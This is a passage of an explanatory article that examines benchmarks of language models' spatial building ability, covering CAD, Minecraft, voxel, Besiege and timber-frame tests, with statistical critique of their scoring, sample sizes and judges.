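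IoU and Chamfer distance also miss errors that matter in manufacturing. *Pointer-CAD v2* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the target's vertices, edges and faces that the model reproduced to within a thousandth of the target's shortest side. The scorer does no rescaling or centring. If a model makes an 80 × 50 × 30 mm block 80.1 mm long, the IoU is 80/80.1 = 0.999. But the tolerance is 0.03 mm, so the four vertices at the far end are wrong, and vertex accuracy is 50%. An edge counts only if both its endpoints are right, which leaves 4 of 12, or 33%. A face counts only if all its edges are right, which leaves one of six.

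Qi and colleagues trained a small model on this kind of data and compared it, on 2,000 parts, with general-purpose models writing CadQuery.

| Model | At most three wrong faces | Vertices | Edges | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.3% | 55.4% | 52.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.2% | 61.0% | 63.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7% | 68.9% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Pointer-CAD v2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 90.9% | 92.2% | 89.3% | 87.9% |

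The general-purpose models are about a year old, and the specialist model was trained on data from the same source as the test, so the comparison between measures should hold up better than the comparison between models. A 0.5-billion-parameter version of Pointer-CAD v2 got 85% of faces right, against 55% for its predecessor, but the median Chamfer distance fell only from 0.24 to 0.19.

Each of these measures divides by the number of elements in the target, so an extra block elsewhere does not lower the score. Qi and colleagues call a part "repairable" if it has at most three wrong faces. The 80.1 mm block does not qualify, although changing one number would fix it.

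### Leaderboards based on votes

A prompt such as "a medieval castle with four towers" has no single correct structure, so a build can't be scored by its IoU with a reference. Ammaar-Alam's *MineBench* instead ranks models by asking visitors which of two builds they prefer. VoxelBench, which Ammaar-Alam credits as an inspiration, also ranks models by votes.

In MineBench, a model normally writes a short JavaScript program that places single blocks, boxes and lines, and the server converts it into a list of coordinates. The builds that people vote on sit in a grid 256 cells wide and must have at least 500 blocks. Visitors see two builds for the same prompt without the models' names, and choose one, a tie or "both bad". MineBench counts "both bad" votes separately, and they don't affect the ratings.

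The ratings follow a version of Glicko, a system that is also common in e-sports. Each model has a rating and a rating deviation (RD), which says how uncertain the rating is. In Glicko-2, for which elementshq's *Rating System* gives the formulas, the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g × (μA − μB))), where g = 1 / √(1 + 3φB² / π²)

Here μ is the rating minus 1500, divided by 173.7, and φ is the RD divided by 173.7. If A has a rating of 1600 and B has 1500 with an RD of 50, A should win 64% of the time. If B is new and has an RD of 350, this drops to 60% because B's rating is less certain. After a vote, ratings change more when the result was more surprising and when the model's RD is high. A model's RD falls as it receives votes and rises over time without them.

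MineBench orders its public list by rating minus twice the RD. A new model with a rating of 1700 and an RD of 120 gets 1460, which places it below an established model with a rating of 1600 and an RD of 40, at 1520. This stops a model from reaching the top through a few lucky votes. Glicko is a reasonable choice. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that it tended to give the most consistent results when researchers compared rating systems on two sets of crowdsourced votes. Arena, a site that ranks models by votes, instead shows uncertainty by listing the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow for each model.

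Good statistics can establish which builds people prefer, but those preferences are weak evidence of spatial correctness. The prompt "A medieval castle with four towers" specifies little beyond the number of towers, so a voter has no positions or sizes to check. Nobody has to use the castle, and MineBench's automatic checks don't test whether anything holds up the towers. The software also removes some mistakes before the vote by deleting blocks outside the grid and merging duplicates. A voter would notice a roof placed beside its house instead of on top, but could easily miss a one-cell gap behind a richly decorated front, and would probably prefer that castle to a plain one without a gap.

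Ammaar-Alam argues that the ranking matches the order most people see in everyday use, with the smartest models on top, and calls this evidence anecdotal. If the argument is right, the votes must reflect a real difference between models, but that difference could be in general ability, taste in design or skill at writing JavaScript as much as in a grasp of space.

### How much a score can move by chance

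Suppose a model's bridge carries its load in 7 of 64 runs. The success rate is 7/64 = 10.9%, but another 64 runs would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true success rates that fit the result. With success rate p, n runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 successes in 64 runs, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 5.4% to 20.9%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 3.3% to 18.6%, but it is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For 0 successes in 64 runs, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, while Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of 5.7%.

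If a second model succeeds in 13 of 64 runs, its rate is 20.3%, nearly twice the first model's. Its interval, 12.3% to 31.7%, overlaps the first model's. Two models can differ even if their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in seven, so the result is suggestive at best. With ten times as many runs and the same rate, the first model's interval would shrink to 8.7% to 13.6%.

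The interval covers only random variation between repeated runs on this bridge, so it does not apply to a longer bridge or to the same bridge in a different simulator.

### Familiar tests and different software

A score also overstates a model's ability if the test material was in its training data, a problem called *contamination*. Building benchmarks are vulnerable because many publish their material. BenchCAD's parts are on the website Hugging Face, and MineBench's code repository includes finished builds. Researchers rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they can't easily measure the effect.

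BenchCAD shows how much a model benefits from having trained on a part family. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, and left ten of the part families out of one copy's training. On the other families, the two did about equally well, with IoUs of 0.757 and 0.753. On the ten families, the copy that had trained on them scored 0.761 and the other 0.464. This gap can arise even if no test part appears in training, so it is not contamination in the strict sense. Giving familiar parts new dimensions, as BenchCAD's generators can, therefore guards against memorised answers, but a model can still benefit from having trained on the same families.

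Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software around the model that supplies the prompt, runs the code and returns any errors. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) shows two sets of results for the same Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Claude Mythos 5 scored 84.3 in OpenAI's reported figures and 88.0 with a harness that Anthropic used. GPT-5.5 also scored 88.0, so whether the two models tie depends on the harness.

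Updating the software that runs a model can change its score. In *Benchmark · Leaderboard*, a comparison of coding agents, all three tracked GPT models scored lower with the May 2026 version of OpenAI's Codex software than with the April version, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved with each version of Claude Code. The test has only ten tasks, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

Text2CAD-Bench allows up to three retries with the error message and keeps the best result, so its invalidity rates are lower than a single attempt would give. Failure rates also depend on the required output format and the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.2 failed on 11.1% of simple shapes in CadQuery and on 32.0% as command sequences. Its failure rate in CadQuery rose to 19.5% when the prompt listed construction steps instead of describing the shape. A fair comparison of two models therefore requires the same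 prompt, output format and number of retries.

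## Benchmarks that ask for blocks at coordinates

The most direct way to test spatial correctness is to ask a model to put blocks at stated positions in a world where nothing falls over. The idea goes back to experiments with people in the video game Minecraft, where players build with cubes on a grid.

### The Minecraft builder task

In 2019, Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier published typed conversations between pairs of Minecraft players. One player, the architect, described a target structure, and the other, the builder, placed the blocks without seeing the target. Madge and Poesio (2024), in *A LLM Benchmark based on the Minecraft Builder Dialog Agent Task*, examined these conversations to find out what a language model would need to understand to act as the builder. Architects rarely conveyed a structure just by naming what it looked like. One said it was time to create the bell,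 but immediately asked for four orange blocks extending down from the middle purple one.

Most instructions took one of three forms, and Madge and Poesio wrote rules to generate test items for each. They tested Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on these items, first asking for a direct answer and then prompting it to reason step by step. The scores are out of 100.

| Form of instruction | Test | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
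|---|---|---|---|
| A position in the grid, such as the upper left corner | Place a block in a given cell, for every cell on the lowest three levels | 43.0 | 76.5 |
| A position next to another block | Add or remove a block beside an existing one, with three other blocks as distractions | 82.0 | 95.8 |
| A simple shape | Build a row, tower, cube or rectangle | 59.0 | 60.3 |

When the model answered directly, it often left out one axis. It also tended to treat south as negative z, although the prompt defined south as positive z, and a worked example corrected this. Piantadosi and Hill's position predicts this kind of error, in which a model represents north and south as opposites but assigns them to the wrong ends of the axis. Written reasoning hardly helped with shapes. Miscounting may be the reason, since a row or cube requires a count as well as a position, but Madge and Poesio don't break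 down the errors.

### Same boards, different wording

*Towards No-Code Programming of Cobots* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, University of Potsdam, 2024) uses a small assembly task instead of Minecraft. The model plays a factory robot that takes instructions in plain English and writes Python to place washers, nuts, screws and bridges on an eight-by-eight grid. A bridge covers two cells and can lie on the board or on other parts, but both ends must be at the same height. A board counts as solved only if every part has the right type, colour, position and place in the stack.

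GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and CodeLlama-34B placed the parts correctly on 97% to 100% of boards when they could write one command per part. The examples in their prompts all came from the top left quarter of the grid and the test boards from the bottom half, so the models were not simply copying positions. They did worse when they had to write a reusable function that works out each part's position from a starting cell. On this task, all of GPT-4's errors and 95% of Claude 3's were wrong locations.

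A year later, in *From Templates to Natural Language*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen studied the effect of changing the instructions' wording. One instruction was to place a green washer in the bottom left corner, a yellow washer to its right, and a red horizontal bridge on top of both. Rows are numbered from 0 at the top, so the green washer belongs in row 7, column 0.

| Model | What its program did | Outcome |
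|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Put the washers in row 7 and the bridge across them | Correct |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Built the same object in row 1 | Ran, but the object is near the top |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Put the second washer below the first one | The simulator rejected the bridge, which had a washer under only one end |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Used `x` and `y` for the starting cell without giving them values | Python error |

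The third mistake broke the rule about bridges, so it produced an error message. Llama 3.3 70B broke no rule, so its mistake shows up only when its output is compared with the target. After training, about 42% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's errors on single-object boards stopped the program, and the rest produced a finished but incorrect board.

In the main experiment, Chalamalasetti and colleagues trained open models on 2,240 boards with template-generated instructions. They then tested the models on new boards, using both template instructions and instructions a person had written for the same boards. Some boards had one object and others repeated an object in a pattern.

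| Who built the board | One object, template | One object, person's wording | Repeated objects, template | Repeated objects, person's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after training | 98% | 68% | 100% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 78% | 72% | 64% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no extra training | 95% | 88% | 98% | 60% |
| A person | – | 98% | – | 76% |

The trained model lost 30 points on one type of board and 46 on the other when only the wording changed, so it had mostly learned to translate the template. The training also barely helped with a related task, colouring cells on a hexagonal grid, where the model's score went from 10% to 11% and a person scored 76%.

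The human builder got 76% of the boards right, so some of the instructions are probably unclear, and Claude Sonnet 4's 60% in the last column is probably closer to the practical limit than it looks. But one person wrote all the instructions and one other person rebuilt the boards, so a different pair might have produced quite different numbers.

### VoxelCodeBench

VoxelCodeBench (Zheng and Bordes, April 2026) returns to three dimensions. Its 220 tasks run inside the game engine Unreal Engine, through a commercial add-on for voxels. Zheng and Bordes chose the add-on partly because its source code is not public, so a model cannot have memorised it. The model's only information about the 47 functions comes from the documentation and examples in the prompt.

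People then looked at four pictures of each result. They recorded whether an object was visible, whether its position, material and shape were right, and how good it looked on a scale of 0 to 10. Zheng and Bordes use the share of results with the right shape as their main score.

| Category | Tasks | Example | GPT-5: right shape | GPT-5: looks | Claude Sonnet 4.5: right shape | Claude Sonnet 4.5: looks |
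|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 80 | A sphere of radius 5 at (10, 0, 10) | 87.5% | 6.81 | 90.3% | 6.77 |
| Geometric | 50 | A cube with a sphere carved out of its centre | 66.7% | 6.56 | 52.8% | 5.28 |
| Artistic | 90 | A small castle with four corner towers | 97.5% | 4.90 | 89.5% | 4.16 |

Both models did best, or nearly best, on the artistic tasks, even though these sound like the hardest. Zheng and Bordes explain that many shapes can satisfy a prompt such as "create a cat", but a geometric prompt has only one right shape. The ratings support this. GPT-5's artistic builds scored by far its lowest for looks, yet raters accepted the shape of nearly all of them, so they must have judged shape less strictly on these tasks.

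Vocabulary matters too. Only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly interpreted "frustum" as a cone or pyramid with its top cut off. Geometric tasks also tend to need the operations for which models made up names, such as a "subtraction" option that has a different name in the API.

GPT-5's overall score of 87.9% is not a possible share of 220 tasks, and its geometric score of 66.7% is not a possible share of 50. The scores do fit 149 rated results exactly, with 28 of 32 correct in the symbolic category, 24 of 36 in the geometric and 79 of 81 in the artistic. If those are the actual counts, over half of the rated results came from the artistic category, which has the loosest prompts. Weighting the three categories equally would give 83.9%. The geometric score would rest on 36 results, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 80%.

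Such small samples also weaken Zheng and Bordes's suggestion that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 represent space in fundamentally different ways. They base it on GPT-5 being better at combining shapes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 being better at single shapes with set dimensions, but both models scored 54.5% on single shapes. The models differed only in combining shapes, where GPT-5 scored 84.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.1%, or about 16 and 8 out of 19.

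### Wrong shapes or empty scenes

VoxelCodeBench's main finding is that models are far better at writing code that runs than at producing the correct result. The logged error rates seem to support this, at 0.8% for GPT-5, 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the human ratings do not. The last column below divides the share of correct shapes by the share of visible objects.

| Model | Visible object | Right position | Right shape | Right shape, among visible objects |
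|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% | 85.8% | 80.4% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 80.4% | 93% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 77.9% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.1% | 72.8% | 69.4% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 70.3% | 66.9% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.5% | 59.5% | 45.2% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.1% | 20.1% | 19.5% | 97% |

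Most failures were empty scenes, and when a model produced something visible, it usually had the right shape. On the counts above, GPT-5 failed 18 times, and 17 of those scenes were empty. At most one of its 12 geometric failures can therefore have been a visible object of the wrong shape, so its weak geometric score would come almost entirely from empty scenes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced more wrong shapes, but 19 of its 28 failures were empty scenes.

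The cause of the empty scenes is unclear. In a caption to sample pictures, Zheng and Bordes attribute the empty ones to code that failed to run. If that explains every empty scene, more than 11% of GPT-5's rated programs failed to run, about 14 times the logged error rate. GPT-5's main difficulty would then have been getting the code to run, which is the opposite of the headline result.

The other possibility is that many programs ran but left nothing to see. In this API, a program first defines a shape and then stamps it into the world. A program that skipped the second step, or put the shape out of the cameras' view, could run to the end and leave an empty scene. That would fit the headline better, but skipping the stamping step has little to do with geometry.

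The error log can't show whether the empty scenes came from programs that reported errors, because it covers a different set of programs. GPT-5's eight listed errors at a rate of 0.8% imply about 1,000 programs, and Gemini 3 Pro's 42 errors at 5.6% imply 750, while the raters seem to have judged about 150 results per model. Someone would have to check the program behind each empty scene for a reported error.

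The position ratings are even less informative. For six of the eight models, the share of results rated as correctly positioned equals the share with a visible object, so for these models raters accepted the position of every object they could see. They worked from pictures, in which an error of one cell is hard to spot, and many prompts don't give a position. A program could compare the scene geometry that the platform exports with the coordinates in the prompt, but the published scores don't include this check.

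Some prompts would also be hard to check that way. One asks for a torus, or ring, above a cube, "both centered at the origin", which is impossible if both centres must be at the same point. The sample solution puts the cube's centre at a height of 5 and the ring's at 15. If the ring lies flat, it floats three units above the cube, which is possible in a world without gravity.

The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Zheng and Bordes reran the artistic tasks for six of the models with at least five worked examples in the prompt instead of two or three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 84.8% to 50.0%, GPT-5 Chat from 94.9% to 61.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 89.5% to 72.0%. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 19.2% to 44.0%, while the scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini changed by less than four points. Zheng and Bordes suggest that the longer prompt diluted the request or that models copied the examples too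 closely, but they didn't test either explanation. Gemini's improvement suggests that its poor overall score reflects difficulty learning an unfamiliar API from a short prompt more than a weak grasp of space.

### MineAnyBuild

Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MineAnyBuild*, took code out of the task. The model fills in a blueprint, which is a list of layers from the ground up. Each layer is a grid of numbers, where 1 might stand for oak planks and −1 always stands for air. In this format, the five-cell-wide arch from earlier would be:

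```
[[[1, -1, -1, -1, 1]],
 [[1, -1, -1, -1, 1]],
 [[1, -1, -1, -1, 1]],
 [[1,  1,  1,  1, 1]]]
```

If the beam were one cell short, the last row would end in −1. Wei and colleagues chose this format because they expected code for a complicated building to turn into a list of single coordinates, with more mistakes in how the points relate to one another. The output is long because the model has to write down the empty cells too. A building in a 20 by 20 by 20 box takes 8,000 numbers, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that models' output limits make the format less than ideal.

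The benchmark has five types of task. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 41.02 out of 100, among the 13 models in the original test.

| Task | Number | What the model does | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | 946 | Designs a blueprint from an instruction and a picture | 3.27 out of 10 |
| Spatial understanding | 473 | Turns a list of every block's coordinates, with a picture, into a blueprint | 4.75 out of 10 |
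| Creativity | 1,419 | Designs a blueprint from a short instruction | 2.73 out of 10 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1,728 | Picks out rotated shapes from pictures | 24.4% |
| Spatial commonsense | 50 | Answers questions about pictures of rooms and buildings | 7.32 out of 10 |

The overall score is the average of the five, including one for 50 commonsense questions that involve no building, so it is a poor summary of building ability. The commonsense questions account for 14.6 of GPT-4o's 41 points. Without the rotation questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro would both rank ahead of GPT-4o, which came first overall. Judging by the answers that Wei and colleagues list for GPT-4o mini, a sixth of the rotation questions were true-or-false and the rest had four options, so guessing would score about 29%, which none of the 13 models reached.

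The gap between valid and good output is much clearer in the building tasks than in VoxelCodeBench. In plan generation, 92% of GPT-4o's blueprints were executable, but those averaged only about 3.5 on a scale where the human-made reference buildings count as 8. The average over all blueprints, with non-executable ones scored 0, was 3.27. Executability is easy to achieve here because a blueprint needs only the right format and has no function names to get wrong.

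A building can also score low because it is plain, even if every block is in the right place. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated pictures of each building on following the instruction (40%), complexity (30%) and looks (30%). An exact comparison with the reference blueprint counts for only 5% of the task score, and Wei and colleagues left it out in most cases. GPT-4.1's ratings agreed reasonably well with human ratings on a sample of 50 buildings (rank correlation 0.76).

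Wei and colleagues divide the failures mainly into two kinds. In a spatial misunderstanding, the model gets the arrangement wrong. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet built the five Olympic rings overlapping instead of flat in the same plane. In an implementation gap, the model describes a sensible building in words but can't turn the description into a correct blueprint. They also found that models fell back on plain boxes when a design was complex. They give examples of each kind but no counts, so their analysis doesn't show which is more common.

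In the spatial understanding task, the instruction lists the coordinates of every block, and the model only has to copy them into the grid. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, still scored only 5.07 for instruction following, where the reference building gets 10. Copying errors like these are the same kind of error as a beam with a missing cell, and a model can make them even if it understands what an arch is.

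Wei and colleagues estimate a building's difficulty from its number of blocks, its height and the volume of the box around it. On a sample of 50 creativity tasks, GPT-4o scored 4.35 on easy buildings, 2.95 on medium ones and 0.10 on hard ones. A blueprint that runs scores at least about 1, so at most about one in ten of the hard ones can have run. The tiers are hard to interpret exactly because the published formula uses a natural logarithm, which would class a hut three blocks wide and four high as hard. Wei and colleagues seem to have intended a base-10 logarithm, which would make the hut medium.

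### Block-building tests from late 2026

All of these scores come from models that are now at least a year old, and the newer benchmarks also check results differently. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, August 2026) has 723 construction instructions for Minecraft in 17 categories. Its team includes Hockenmaier, one of the researchers behind the original builder conversations. Experts wrote the instructions by hand, which avoids the template problem that the Potsdam group found. A program checks the results, so catching a one-cell error doesn't depend on a rater noticing it in a picture.

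Open-ended requests still need a judge, and *WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) found that the usual kinds of judge make different mistakes. Five frontier models wrote code for the same request, a floating voxel island with ten types of landscape, physics, and changing seasons and times of day. A judge's conclusions from reading the code differed from its conclusions from looking at pictures on 32% of the required items. In most of these cases, the code contained something that no picture showed, though pictures from fixed viewpoints also missed small details.

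Bakshi then removed features from the worlds. A judge that only read the code still gave full credit for four of the five removed features, because their code remained in the file. Bakshi's own judge moves around the running world, turns its clock forward and backward, and reads the code. It cut the points for removed features from 5.44 to 3.55 out of 7.11, and most of the credit it still gave was for code that never ran. This may be relevant to VoxelCodeBench's empty scenes, since a program can contain every line needed for a castle and still show nothing. WorldBench has only one prompt, so it is better evidence about judges than about which model builds best.

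The newest models are also harder to tell apart. In October 2026 results from the building test LMBuild, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on many measures. Specialist systems sometimes beat them on a single measure without necessarily producing a good structure overall. The 3D generator Cube3D, for example, scored 96.5 on one measure and 3.8 on another.

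## Benchmarks whose structures must stand or move

In most block-building tests nothing falls, so a castle can float in mid-air and still score well. BuildArena has models build vehicles, bridges and rockets in a video game with gravity, then tests them. DreamHouse has models frame timber houses and checks the frames against engineering rules, without simulation.

### A game that refuses impossible moves

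In the game Besiege, players build machines from parts and watch them work or fall apart. The benchmark uses six of the game's more than 70 kinds of parts: wooden cubes, powered wheels, water cannons, torches, rigid braces, and ropes with winches. Every machine starts from a single stone block.

People build in Besiege by looking at the machine and placing parts by hand, and the game's geometry code is not public. *BuildArena* therefore provides a library that reproduces the building operations for a language model. The model attaches a part by naming an existing block and one of its faces. The library calculates where the new part goes, checks for conflicts, and either returns a text description of the new state or rejects the move and gives the reason. In a test on one 49-part machine, rebuilt by hand in Besiege, no part's position differed from the library's by more than about 1.4 millionths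 of a block's width.

The library rejects overlapping parts, so a finished machine cannot contain any. In BesiegeField, a related project that uses the same game, the model describes the whole machine at once, and parts still collide.

One model plays five roles, each with its own prompt. The Planner turns the task into a plan. The Drafter lists the parts and the face each one attaches to, and the Reviewer checks for collisions and sends the draft back until it is acceptable. Guidance then gives one building instruction at a time, and the Builder turns each instruction into a call to the library. For vehicles, a Controller also decides which keys to press and when.

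The researchers tried removing roles with Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, on the shortest bridge.

| Roles | Bridges that held | Moves the library refused |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 45.3% | 1.4% |
| Guidance and Builder | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Builder alone | 22.6% | 44.7% |

With only Guidance and the Builder, nearly all of the model's moves were legal, but it built almost no working bridges. The full team's advantage was less consistent on harder tasks.

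### Vehicles, bridges and rockets

Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, each made 64 attempts at each of nine tasks. The table compares GPT-5 with the other eight models.

| Task | What the model has to build | GPT-5 | Best of the others | Others that never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport 1 | A vehicle that drives to a target | 78.1% | 25.0% | 0 |
| Transport 2 | A machine that carries a load there | 23.4% | 4.7% | 3 |
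| Transport 3 | A machine that carries a larger load there and back | 26.6% | 15.6% | 0 |
| Support 1 | A bridge over a gap 5 blocks wide | 85.9% | 46.9% | 0 |
| Support 2 | A bridge over a gap 10 blocks wide | 59.4% | 15.6% | 3 |
| Support 3 | A bridge over a gap 20 blocks wide | 10.9% | 3.1% | 7 |
| Lift 1 | A rocket engine with more thrust than weight | 95.3% | 31.2% | 1 |
| Lift 2 | A rocket that takes off | 10.9% | 31.2% | 4 |
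| Lift 3 | A rocket assembled from a separate engine and frame | 17.2% | 3.1% | 7 |

In the bridge tasks, the simulator drops the bridge onto the two edges of the gap with nothing holding it in place, then gradually increases a load at its middle. A bridge too short to reach both edges scores 0. On the 5-block gap, the other models succeeded in 7.8% to 46.9% of attempts. On the 10-block gap, six of the eight were below 5%, and on the 20-block gap only Seed-1.6 built any bridge that held.

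As the gap grew, GPT-5's average part count rose from 40 to 80 and then 116, but its average maximum load fell from 325 to 178 and then 25. Models could build the two longer bridges, but not the shortest, in up to three sections and join these afterwards, so the results don't show whether span or assembly caused most of the difficulty. GPT-5's 10.9% success rate on the longest gap is a rough estimate because it comes from only 7 successes in 64 attempts.

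A small spatial error can ruin a machine such as the rocket engine. A water cannon can lift 1.6 units of mass, and heating it with a torch multiplies its thrust by 8.6. The cannon weighs 1.5, the torch 1 and the starting block 0.25, so the simplest engine weighs 2.75. If the torch doesn't heat the cannon, the ratio of thrust to weight is 1.6 / 2.75 = 0.58, and the engine stays on the ground. If it does, the ratio is 13.76 / 2.75 = 5.0.

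The torch heats only a ball of radius 0.3 around its flame. Suppose the model hangs the cannon on the east face of the starting block, pointing down, and puts the torch on the north face, pointing east. By the published dimensions, the centre of the flame is 1 unit north of the cannon's centre, and the cannon extends at most 0.5 units north of its centre, so the heat misses it by at least 0.2 units. Both parts are on free faces and nothing overlaps, so the library should accept them.

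GPT-5's engines averaged a ratio of 4.3, close to that of the simplest hot engine. Seven of the other eight models averaged between 0.5 and 1.0, which suggests that most of their cannons were cold.

### Refused moves and second attempts

The most common errors during construction were placing a part where it overlapped another and attaching a part to a face that was already occupied. Both errors come from failing to account for the parts already in place. Studies of text stories found that models don't keep a running record of the state, but BuildArena's library supplies a description after each move, so the models were often given this information and did not use it correctly.

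The newest commercial models now rarely make this kind of error. In the October 2026 LMBuild tests, where models also build by calling tools, Liu and colleagues counted references to parts the model had never placed. Open models made 7.2 such errors per 100 calls, and commercial models made 0.3.

GPT-5 and GPT-4o succeeded less often on the shortest gap when the prompt included a written description of a good bridge, one that carries a load of 1,000. GPT-5's success rate fell from 85.9% to 65.6%, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance. GPT-4o's fell from 40.6% to 25.0%, which could be due to chance.

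The researchers think the models copied the example's design instead of working one out. The example is also complicated, with a deck of 35 blocks, 6 blocks of guard rail, 10 blocks of pillar and 28 braces. That is about twice as many parts as GPT-5 used on average without an example, so a model that copies it has many more chances to make a mistake. A simpler example might have helped, but the researchers tested only this one.

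The researchers gave Seed-1.6 the simulation results for 18 of its failed bridges for the shortest gap and let it try again. Thirteen passed on the second attempt, and all 18 had passed by the fifth.

This overstates how much the feedback helped, because Seed-1.6 already succeeded in 45.3% of first attempts. At that rate, retrying without feedback should succeed for about 8 of the 18 bridges on the second attempt and 16 by the fifth. The feedback probably did help, since 13 bridges succeeded on the second attempt, but the experiment had no comparison group of plain retries.

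Feedback barely helped with rockets. Three models that had never built a rocket that took off received an extra "analyst" role, which studied the flight data and suggested improvements. Over four further rounds of 64 attempts, the best result was 2 successes in a round, by DeepSeek-3.1. Each model's rockets also reached a lower average height in the last round than in the first. A cannon that stays cold can be as easy to fix as a bridge that sags in the middle, but the model has to notice that the torch is 0.2 units too far away to heat it.

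### The bridges that were too easy

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce also began with bridges. In the pilot for *How Far Are Vision-Language Models from Constructing the Real World?*, they showed frontier models a picture of a truss or arch bridge and asked for a matching design that had to pass 26 engineering tests. The models succeeded on the first try.

A program generated each bridge from a few numbers, including its length, height and number of panels, and a model could read these off the picture. Suppose a truss looks ten times as long as it is high and has ten panels. If the model sets the length to 30 metres, the height is 3 metres and each panel is 3 metres long. The length-to-height ratio is then 10, within the range of 7 to 11 that one test requires, and the panels' proportions are 1.0, within the range of 0.65 to 1.40 that another requires. The model passes both tests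 without considering what carries the load.

A model can pass a benchmark's strict engineering tests when the program that turns the model's numbers into a structure already has the engineering built in. BuildArena rules out this shortcut because the model has to choose every part.

Yang and colleagues therefore switched to timber houses, where cladding hides most of the structure. DreamHouse contains 26,543 house frames in 13 styles, such as barns, ranch houses and A-frames. Each frame has 133 to 1,548 pieces of timber. The model receives five views of either the bare frame or the finished exterior, and writes Python code that builds a frame in Blender.

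### Following the load to the ground

A program then tests the frame using only the position and size of each piece. The *load-path test* checks that every piece is connected to the ground. It draws an axis-aligned box around each piece and treats two pieces as touching if their boxes are no more than 5 cm apart in any direction. Any piece that reaches below a height of 10 cm counts as supported. So does any piece that touches a supported piece, and the program repeats this step until nothing changes. The house fails if any piece remains unsupported.

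In a sound wall, the sill is on the ground, the studs touch the sill, the top plate touches the studs and the rafters touch the top plate, so all of them end up marked. A joist that stops 20 cm short of the wall at both ends, and touches nothing else, stays unmarked.

The test checks contact but not balance. The arch with the short beam would pass, because the beam touches one pillar and the pillar stands on the ground. The box around a sloping rafter also includes a lot of empty air beneath it, so a piece in that air counts as touching the rafter. Another test requires every stud and rafter to have a connection near its top and its bottom, but does not cover joists.

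### How far a joist may bend

The *deflection test* calculates how much each floor joist sags under load. For a joist that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, the sag in the middle is:

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI), where I = bh³ / 12

Here w is the load on each metre of joist, L is the span, E is the stiffness of the wood, b is the joist's width and h is its height. Yang and colleagues use w = 1,900 N/m and E = 12 GPa for every joist. The sag may not exceed L/360, plus a tolerance of 8%.

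Take a joist 38 mm wide and 235 mm high. Its I is 0.038 × 0.235³ / 12 = 4.11 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴, so EI is about 493,000 N·m². With a span of 3.8 metres:

δ = 5 × 1,900 × 3.8⁴ / (384 × 493,000) = 0.0105 m

The joist sags 10.5 mm, and the limit is 3,800 / 360 = 10.6 mm, so it passes. If the model makes the span 4.0 metres, the sag grows to 12.8 mm while the limit grows only to 11.1 mm, or 12.0 mm with the tolerance, and the joist fails. The extra 20 cm is enough because sag grows with the fourth power of the span and the limit only in proportion to it. The longest span that passes is about 3.91 metres, and a joist 9 cm longer than that looks correct in a picture of the whole house.

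The test also detects a wrong rotation. If the model lays the same joist flat, b becomes 235 mm and h becomes 38 mm, which makes it 38 times less stiff. Over 3.8 metres it would sag about 40 cm. A separate test of timber sizes would miss this error because it compares only the two smallest dimensions, which rotation doesn't change, with a list of standard sizes.

The test applies the same 1,900 N/m load to joists 406 mm and 610 mm apart, and the rules allow both spacings. Joists at the wider spacing each carry 50% more floor, so the test is more lenient on them.

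### Ten tests or sixteen

The remaining tests cover the spans the building code allows, joist spacing, the supports under raised beams, and how much of the house the roof covers. Yang and colleagues define ten tests in total, and their project page, *DreamHouse*, also gives ten. But elsewhere in their paper, including in the caption above the main results, they refer to 16, so it is unclear which tests the published pass rates include.

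The ten tests amount to eight separate requirements. One test requires every piece to have a path to the ground, which repeats the load-path test. Two others overlap because one requires the roof to cover at least 70% of the floor area and the other allows at most 20% of that area to be uncovered, so any roof that passes the second also passes the first.

### Sound frames for the wrong house

Yang and colleagues compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash using three procedures:

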